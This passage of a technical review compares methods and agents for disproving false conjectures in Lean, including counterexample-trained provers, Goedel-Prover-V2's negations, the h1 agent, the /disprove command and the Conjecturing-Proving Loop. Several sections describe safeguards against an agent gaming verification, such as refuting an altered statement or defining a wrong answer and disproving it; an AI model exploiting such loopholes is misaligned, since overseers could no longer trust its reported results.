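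Veri-Formalize is the closest of the three to self-training, where a translator produces a statement and no one knows whether it is false. The trained pair settled about 6% of these problems on the first attempt and 10% with nine attempts. Even a model that specializes in counterexamples would therefore leave most such statements undecided. It might settle a larger share in a typical training set if the process that selected the unprovable problems left out the easiest errors.

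### Most of the improvement came from the prover

The trained system has an additional model to propose values, which gives it an advantage over a prover on its own. To separate this advantage from the effect of training, Li and colleagues also tested the original models together and replaced one trained model at a time with its original version:

| Proposer | Prover | Validation, 1 attempt | For-Counter, 1 attempt | For-Counter, 9 attempts |
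|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 26.2% | 14.1% | 21.0% |
| Trained | Original | 30.9% | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Original | Trained | 47.2% | 19.1% | 27.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 49.8% | 20.9% | 28.5% |

On For-Counter, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 127 problems on the first attempt without a proposer, and about 149 with the original proposer. Training both models raised the first-attempt total to 222. About a quarter of the improvement came from adding a proposer, and the rest came from training. With nine attempts, the original proposer made almost no difference, because the prover already solved 224 problems alone.

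Training the prover helped much more than training the proposer. Some of this gain may have come from the prover learning to find counterexamples itself, and not only to write better Lean, since it can ignore the proposed value. Comparing the value in each accepted proof with the value in the prompt would show how often the prover used its own.

The improvement at the first attempt was also much smaller on For-Counter than on the validation problems, 6.8 percentage points compared with 23.6. Some decline is normal on problems from a different source, but the validation score may also be too high. One theorem often yields several problems, so if Li and colleagues divided the problems at random, many validation problems differ from a training problem only in which hypothesis is missing.

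The models stopped improving about halfway through training, after roughly 280,000 problems. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the data is redundant. They also blame the small size of the models, since the proposer often gets simple calculations wrong. Improvement is also limited because some of the problems have no counterexample. By the end of training, allowing nine attempts instead of one raised the share of validation problems solved by only about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for the original models.

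Dropping more hypotheses in the same way would therefore probably add little. The tactic can generate hundreds of thousands of problems in a few days, but each is a known theorem with one hypothesis removed. Many may have equally simple counterexamples, such as zero or a negative number. A smaller dataset that required a wider range of constructions might be more useful.

### How Goedel-Prover-V2 uses negations

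Li and colleagues list Goedel-Prover-V2 among several earlier provers that try to disprove statements they cannot prove. Goedel-Prover-V2 uses expert iteration and reinforcement learning, and its training set includes negated statements from two sources.

The first source is the prover's own failed proofs. These often contain intermediate goals that Lean accepts as well-formed but that the prover failed to prove. The tactic `extract_goal` turns each of these goals, with its hypotheses, into a separate statement. Some of these statements are false. For example, a bad attempt to prove that n² + n is always even might try to show that n is even, which gives the false statement "every natural number is even". Lin and colleagues therefore add both the extracted statement and its negation to the training set.

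Language models supply the other negations. Qwen3-32B writes easier versions of problems that the prover has not solved and harder versions of those it has. After each version is translated into Lean, Qwen3-8B votes three times on whether the translation is faithful. Qwen3-32B then judges four times whether the statement is correct and whether it is too simple. If it judges the statement incorrect at least three times, the system replaces the statement with its negation. The system discards a statement as too simple only if all four judgments agree.

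The vote saves computation because the prover does not have to search for proofs of both a statement and its negation. But if the vote rejects a true statement, the prover loses a valid problem and gets a negation that has no proof. Lin and colleagues accept this loss to produce data faster. The error cannot put a false theorem into the fine-tuning data, because Lean still has to accept a proof of the negation.

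The paper's example shows a statement and its closed negation. The statement is that every natural number a with a = 4 is prime:

```lean
theorem fourIsPrime (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) : a.Prime := by sorry

theorem fourIsPrimeNeg :
    ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime := by sorry
```

Lin and colleagues write that adding negations trains the model to recognize both true and false propositions, but their method does not train this ability directly. Expert iteration keeps only successful proofs, so the training data includes "not every number is even" with a proof, but never "every number is even" with the label "false". The model learns to prove negated statements that someone has already selected or paired with their opposites, which is a separate skill from deciding which member of a pair to attempt.

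The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. We cannot tell how much the negations contributed, because Lin and colleagues study the effects of self-correction, reinforcement learning and averaging the weights of several models, but do not train a version without negations. They also do not report how many negated statements the training set contains or how many the prover proved.

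The comparison on For-Counter gives a little indirect evidence, and it does not show that the negations made Goedel-Prover-V2 particularly good at finding counterexamples. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 89 problems with one attempt and 215 with nine. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which supplied Goedel-Prover-V2's initial training proofs, solved 127 and 224. STP, whose self-play does not include disproofs, solved 101 and 179.

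The effect might be hidden for several reasons. The negations may be a small part of the data, and Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the provers that also attempt disproofs. Length limits could also matter. Lin and colleagues normally allow Goedel-Prover-V2 30,000 tokens per proof, while Li and colleagues limited their own two models to 4,096. If Li and colleagues applied the same limit to the other provers, it may have cut off many of Goedel-Prover-V2's long answers.

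### Whether practice at disproving improves proving

Li and colleagues clearly made their models better at disproving by training them on disproofs. They also say in the abstract that the method improves theorem proving, but they report only tests of finding counterexamples, which don't measure whether the trained prover became better or worse at proving ordinary theorems.

To prove that an object with certain properties exists, a prover usually has to construct one and check it. Verifying a counterexample takes the same work, so the training should help with existence theorems. It may not help with a long induction or an inequality that holds for all real numbers, and after 56 rounds of existence problems the prover might even have become worse at these. One could check this by running DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on miniF2F before and after the training. Lin and colleagues report that the original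 model solves about 75.6% of the test problems with 32 attempts per problem.

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from work on proofs in ordinary language. Li, Kuang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,025 proofs that use counterexamples or special examples. They report that the model improved on their own benchmark and performed well on other mathematical benchmarks. They conclude that learning to reason with counterexamples improves general mathematical ability.

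GPT-4o selected and rewrote the training proofs, and either step may have contributed to the gain. From more than 30,000 candidates, it kept any proof that met at least one of several loose criteria, so the set is not limited to disproofs. It then made the proofs shorter and their examples more explicit. The gain supports the use of counterexamples only to the extent that a similar set of rewritten ordinary proofs would have helped less. Even then, the result might not carry over to Lean, where the prover also has to construct a proof that passes the kernel.

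Progress since Goedel-Prover-V2 does not settle the question either. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-billion-parameter prover that solves 93.0% of the miniF2F test problems. They also alter known statements, for example by simplifying or generalizing them, to obtain more training data. Their prover writes one proof for each variant and does not try to refute any of them. A filter then checks, without running Lean, that the proof refers to the right statement.

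A false variant can therefore enter the training set together with an invalid proof. Leang and colleagues ran Lean on a random sample of 2,000 variants and found that 87.8% of the proofs were valid. The other 12.2% include bad proofs of true statements, so the share of false variants is probably lower. This method avoids checking every proof, but it gives up the main safeguard of expert iteration, that the model learns only from verified successes.

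The strong result suggests that a prover can do well without searching for disproofs of its altered statements. Disproofs may still be useful, because Leang and colleagues obtained most of their initial proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained on negations. Any benefit from that training could have passed to its successor.

AlphaProof trains on both proofs and disproofs, but Hubert and colleagues do not separate their effects. Hypothesis dropping would make a controlled experiment fairly easy, because every disproof problem comes from a theorem with a known proof, so the training sets would cover the same subjects. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a prover on the original theorems, another on the disproofs and a third on an equal mixture, with the same number of proof tokens for each. Testing all three on miniF2F and For-Counter would show whether practice at disproving helps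 with ordinary theorems, and whether practice at proving helps just as much with counterexamples.

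## h1 and Lean Disprove: agents that choose between proof and disproof

DeepSeek-Prover, AlphaProof and the verifier for server software follow fixed rules for when to attempt a disproof. They search for a proof and a disproof at once, pick one at random for each attempt, or try the negation after a set number of failures. Two systems from 2026 leave the choice to an *agent*, a language model that edits files and calls tools over many turns. An agent can react to what it learns about a conjecture, such as finding that a case it needs for the proof is false. It can also misjudge the conjecture, so it matters whether anything checks its judgement.

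### Why difficulty does not count as evidence in h1

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Meta that connects a general-purpose language model to Lean. The model edits a working file, and Lean compiles each edit and returns errors and open goals. After a limited number of turns, such as 50, the model submits the file to an independent checker. If the checker rejects it, a second model call, the *reflection*, summarizes the attempt, and the agent continues from the current file. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or a disproof, or when the budget runs out.

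The agent's instructions warn that a target may be false. They allow a disproof only if the agent has a concrete counterexample that it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, n = 40 is a counterexample. For the claim that 991n² + 1 is never a perfect square for positive n, the agent could prove the negation without the 29-digit counterexample, because Mathlib contains the theorem that m² − dn² = 1 has an integer solution with n ≠ 0 whenever d is positive and not a perfect square.

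The agent is not allowed to switch to disproof just because a proof seems hard, long or impossible, because people call the problem open, or because it vaguely remembers a refutation from the literature. Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a statement is false. Using the model Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed in eleven attempts to prove a theorem in group theory, which together took 255 hours and cost $6,000. But the theorem is true. Another system, MerLean, proved it with the same model, and h1 itself proved it with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

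A similar rule applies to the reflection. The agent does not remember earlier iterations and treats the summary as authoritative, so one wrong guess that a theorem is false could misdirect all later work. The summary must therefore label such a guess as the agent's own unconfirmed conclusion, and it must not pass on a plan to disprove the theorem based only on a hunch.

The agent's instructions state that a target may be false, but the reflection model's instructions state that every theorem is "meant to be proved". The agent's instructions also include a long appeal never to give up on a proof. This bias towards proving suits benchmarks, where most statements are true, but it would suit generated conjectures less well, since a fifth or more of them may be false.

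Moalla and colleagues tested their detailed instructions against one-line versions on six open problems posed by Paul Erdős. One attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six with the short ones, with each attempt limited to $150. The detailed version also includes explanations of the tools and encouragement to persist, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the rule on disproofs.

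### Two accepted forms of disproof

To submit a disproof, the agent adds `.disproof` to the theorem's name and states the negation in one of two forms. The preferred form is the closed negation. The following example is a false claim that every entry of every list is 0:

```lean
theorem entries_zero (l : List ℕ) (i : ℕ)
    (h : i < l.length) : l[i] = 0 := by
  sorry

theorem entries_zero.disproof :
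    ¬ ∀ (l : List ℕ) (i : ℕ) (h : i < l.length), l[i] = 0 := by
  intro h
  have h' := h [1] 0 (by simp)
  simp at h'
```

The other form is a "pushed" negation, in which the "not" has moved inward past the quantifiers. It is logically equivalent but easier to get wrong, because the checker compares formal expressions and there are many ways to write the same content. For example, the negation of n² < 2ⁿ could be ¬(n² < 2ⁿ) or 2ⁿ ≤ n².

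Statements whose later parts depend on earlier ones are harder to negate. In the example, `l[i]` makes sense only where Lean has a proof that i is less than the length of the list. The usual pattern "hypothesis and not conclusion" gives `i < l.length ∧ l[i] ≠ 0`, which Lean rejects because the second half cannot use the first as a proof. The correct version is `∃ h : i < l.length, l[i] ≠ 0`. The closed negation avoids these problems because the agent only has to copy the original variables and hypotheses and put ¬ in front.

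Lean sorts types into numbered levels called universes, which complicates disproving statements about all types. A theorem can cover an arbitrary level u, and the agent must keep this generality in the disproof. A counterexample at level 0, such as the integers, may therefore need to be copied to level u with Lean's `ULift`.

In rare cases this requirement is too strict. For example, the claim that every type at level u has the same size as some type at level 0 is true for u = 0 but false for u = 1, where some types are too large. Neither the claim nor its negation can therefore be proved for arbitrary u. Olšák (2026) raised this problem in *Checking disproofs with comparator*, a discussion among Lean users, and suggested allowing a disproof at a single chosen level, but saw no strong practical need for this.

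### Tying the disproof to the original

The discussion was about Comparator, the Lean project's tool for comparing a submission with a given statement. Comparator requires the two statements to be identical, so it rejects every disproof. Its developer, Henrik Böving, declined to add an option for disproofs because a "yes" from the tool should have one clear meaning. He suggested writing a separate challenge with "not" in front of the statement.

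Moalla and colleagues instead chose SafeVerify, partly because it supports disproofs. According to its documentation, SafeVerify takes two compiled files, the target and the submission, and replays both through Lean's kernel. It checks that each theorem in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name and type, and it allows only the three standard axioms. For h1, it also accepts a theorem with the `.disproof` name if its statement is a supported negation of the target.

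The protection depends on a separate target file, which h1 compiles from the original statement and stores where the agent cannot reach it. The checker takes only the source file from the agent and recompiles it in a sandbox without network access. Suppose the target is that n² + n + 41 is prime for n < 40, and the agent accidentally deletes the hypothesis n < 40 and refutes the rest. Lean would accept the proof, but SafeVerify would reject it because it does not negate the stored statement.

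### What h1 refuted

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets from *Formal Conjectures* that they had selected as open. It settled eight of them, all with proofs. It also produced short disproofs of several other targets, but these exposed errors in the Lean versions and did not refute the intended conjectures. Moalla and colleagues do not report how many disproofs h1 found or describe any that the checker rejected. h1 does not train a model, so a disproof ends the run but earns no training reward.

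One disproof concerned the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, an open problem about spaces that resemble the four-dimensional sphere. The Lean version omitted the *Hausdorff* condition, which requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Without it, some spaces satisfy the hypotheses but are not equivalent to the sphere. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have since added the condition.

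Correcting a statement can also make a proof possible. Two of the eight proved targets come from *Written on the Wall II*, and Moalla and colleagues had to correct both statements before h1 proved them. The Lean version of number 100 used a graph's vertex degrees, while the source uses those of the graph's complement, which has an edge exactly where the graph has none.

Problems that ask for an answer create a loophole. Suppose the task is to find x with 2x = 10, and the Lean file leaves x for the agent to define. The agent could define x as 6 and then disprove 2 · 6 = 10. This disproof is valid, but it shows only that 6 is a wrong answer. Moalla and colleagues do not count such results. Axiom Math, whose service AXLE also checks Lean proofs, closes the loophole by requiring a disproof to work for every possible answer. In this example, the agent would have to prove that 2x is never 10, which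 is false because x = 5 is a solution.

### Lean Disprove: choosing a method

h1 has no special tools for finding counterexamples. The agent can evaluate small cases in Lean, but it has to decide how to search. *Lean Disprove* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes `/disprove`, a command that organizes this search for coding agents. It belongs to the open-source package lean4-skills.

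The command runs a six-phase cycle on a Lean goal, with a limited budget. It profiles the goal, consults prior knowledge, selects a method from a registry and searches for a *witness*, a candidate counterexample. It then assembles a proof of the negation that fits the form of the goal. For example, to refute "A and B", it is enough to refute either part.

The registry includes decision procedures, finite enumeration, random sampling and external scripts. The best choice depends on the conjecture, as some earlier examples illustrate:

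| False conjecture | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x³ = x for every x modulo 7 | Decision procedure | Lean can check all seven cases |
| n² + n + 41 is always prime | Enumeration or sampling | Counterexamples are small and common |
| Every group is commutative | External SAT solver | Random tables are almost never groups |
| 991n² + 1 is never a square for n > 0 | External number-theory script | The smallest counterexample has 29 digits |

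External scripts can also call SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories. Scripts widen the search, and the user doesn't have to trust them because the command never accepts their answers directly. In the last example, a script would solve m² − 991n² = 1, and Lean would only have to multiply numbers of about 30 digits. Axiom Math's *disprove*, a tool in AXLE with the same purpose, also tries to prove the negation and relies partly on Plausible.

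### The three verdicts

*Lean Disprove* distinguishes three outcomes:

- `REFUTED`: Lean has accepted the refutation.
- `WITNESS-UNCERTIFIED`: the search found a candidate, but the command could not certify it in Lean.
- `INCONCLUSIVE`: the search found no candidate.

Only the first outcome disproves the conjecture. The other two leave it undecided, but an uncertified witness shows where more work might succeed, even though the witness may be wrong. For the false claim that x² is never 2 for a real number x, a numerical solver might return 1.41421356, whose square is only close to 2. That value is still a useful hint because it is close to the correct counterexample, √2.

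A candidate may also be right but hard to check. An external program could propose Beeley's 18-vertex graph as a counterexample to conjecture 194 of *Written on the Wall II*. Lean would then need a proof that no path visits every vertex, and a brute-force proof would have to rule out 18! (about 6 × 10¹⁵) orders. The short argument about vertices with a single edge avoids this enumeration, but a script that only outputs the graph does not supply that argument.

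A system trained on these verdicts would have to keep them separate. Counting uncertified witnesses as refutations would label some true conjectures false, and counting inconclusive searches as evidence of truth would favour false conjectures with rare counterexamples.

According to the abstract, a pilot benchmark showed that the command certifies counterexamples that "a bare decision procedure cannot reach" and never refutes a true statement. The abstract gives neither the benchmark's size nor its scores. Both findings are modest. A decision procedure such as `decide` cannot normally handle a claim about all natural numbers, so even simple sampling would find counterexamples that it cannot. The kernel already prevents refutations of true statements, so the second finding mainly confirms that the command reports Lean's result correctly. A comparison with Plausible, or with a prover working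 on the closed negation, would better show how many false conjectures the command misses.

### The Conjecturing-Proving Loop: giving up without a disproof

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) gives the model more freedom to abandon a conjecture. In its Conjecturing-Proving Loop, a model writes conjectures, which "do not need to be true", and the prover gets up to 16 attempts to prove each one. Proved theorems join a library that the conjecturer and the prover both read in later rounds. If the model decides that a conjecture is not provable, it returns an empty string, and the loop drops the conjecture without checking that decision.

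The option to give up can save a lot of work. Suppose that 30% of conjectures are false and that each trial on a true one succeeds with probability 0.2. Without the option, a false conjecture takes all 16 trials, while a true one takes 4.9 on average. The table compares this with two kinds of judgement that the model might make on the first trial:

| Assumed judgement | Theorems per 100 conjectures | Trials per theorem |
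|---|---|---|
| Never gives up | 68 | 12.1 |
| Gives up on all false conjectures and no true ones | 68 | 5.4 |
| Gives up on all false conjectures and 10% of true ones | 61 | 5.6 |

On these numbers, even an imperfect judgement cuts the compute needed per theorem by more than half. But it also loses 10% of the true conjectures, and these are probably mainly the hard theorems that the loop was designed to find, because a model is more likely to label a theorem unprovable when it cannot find a proof.

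Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the loop would rediscover a theorem about α-open sets, a kind of set in topology. It did so in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop that wrote each statement together with its proof never found it, although it produced about three times as many theorems. The model could not prove the theorem without the library, even in ordinary language, so it could realistically have given up on the theorem by mistake.

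A further experiment shows how much the prover's failures depend on its context. The prover retried 2,123 theorems that the loop had already proved. It failed on 17 when given the earlier library as context and on 188 when given only the definitions. All 188 are true, so a rule that permanently discarded a conjecture after a failure would have lost them.

The loop's check for duplicates may also discard a true conjecture because it follows from a false one. Before the proof stage, the loop uses Lean's `exact?` command to test whether a new conjecture follows immediately from known results, and discards it if it does. The known results include other conjectures that have passed this test but have no proof yet. If one of them is the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the loop would discard the true version with n < 40, which follows immediately from it.

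### Errors that each design permits

| System | A true conjecture abandoned | A false conjecture pursued | A disproof of an altered statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | When the budget runs out | Until the agent finds evidence or the budget runs out | The checker rejects it |
| `/disprove` | Not by the command itself | After an inconclusive search | Possible if the agent changes the goal first |
| Conjecturing-Proving Loop | Whenever the model wrongly judges it unprovable | For up to 16 trials | Does not arise |

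h1's results on PutnamBench suggest how a faulty statement can go unnoticed. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems. The maintainers later corrected the Lean version of one of the remaining two, from the 2013 competition, and seven of eight new attempts then succeeded. Moalla and colleagues do not say whether the earlier version was false. If it was, the agent worked on it without finding the disproof that would have exposed the error.

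`/disprove` relies partly on an instruction to keep agents from altering statements. *Lean 4 Theorem Proving*, the package's guide for agents, forbids changing a theorem's statement unless the user asks for it. If a proof seems to need such a change, the agent must stop and discuss it. Under separate rules, the agent may redraft statements that it wrote itself while translating mathematics into Lean. These statements are generated conjectures, and disproving one draft does not disprove the next, so the system has to treat each new draft as undecided.
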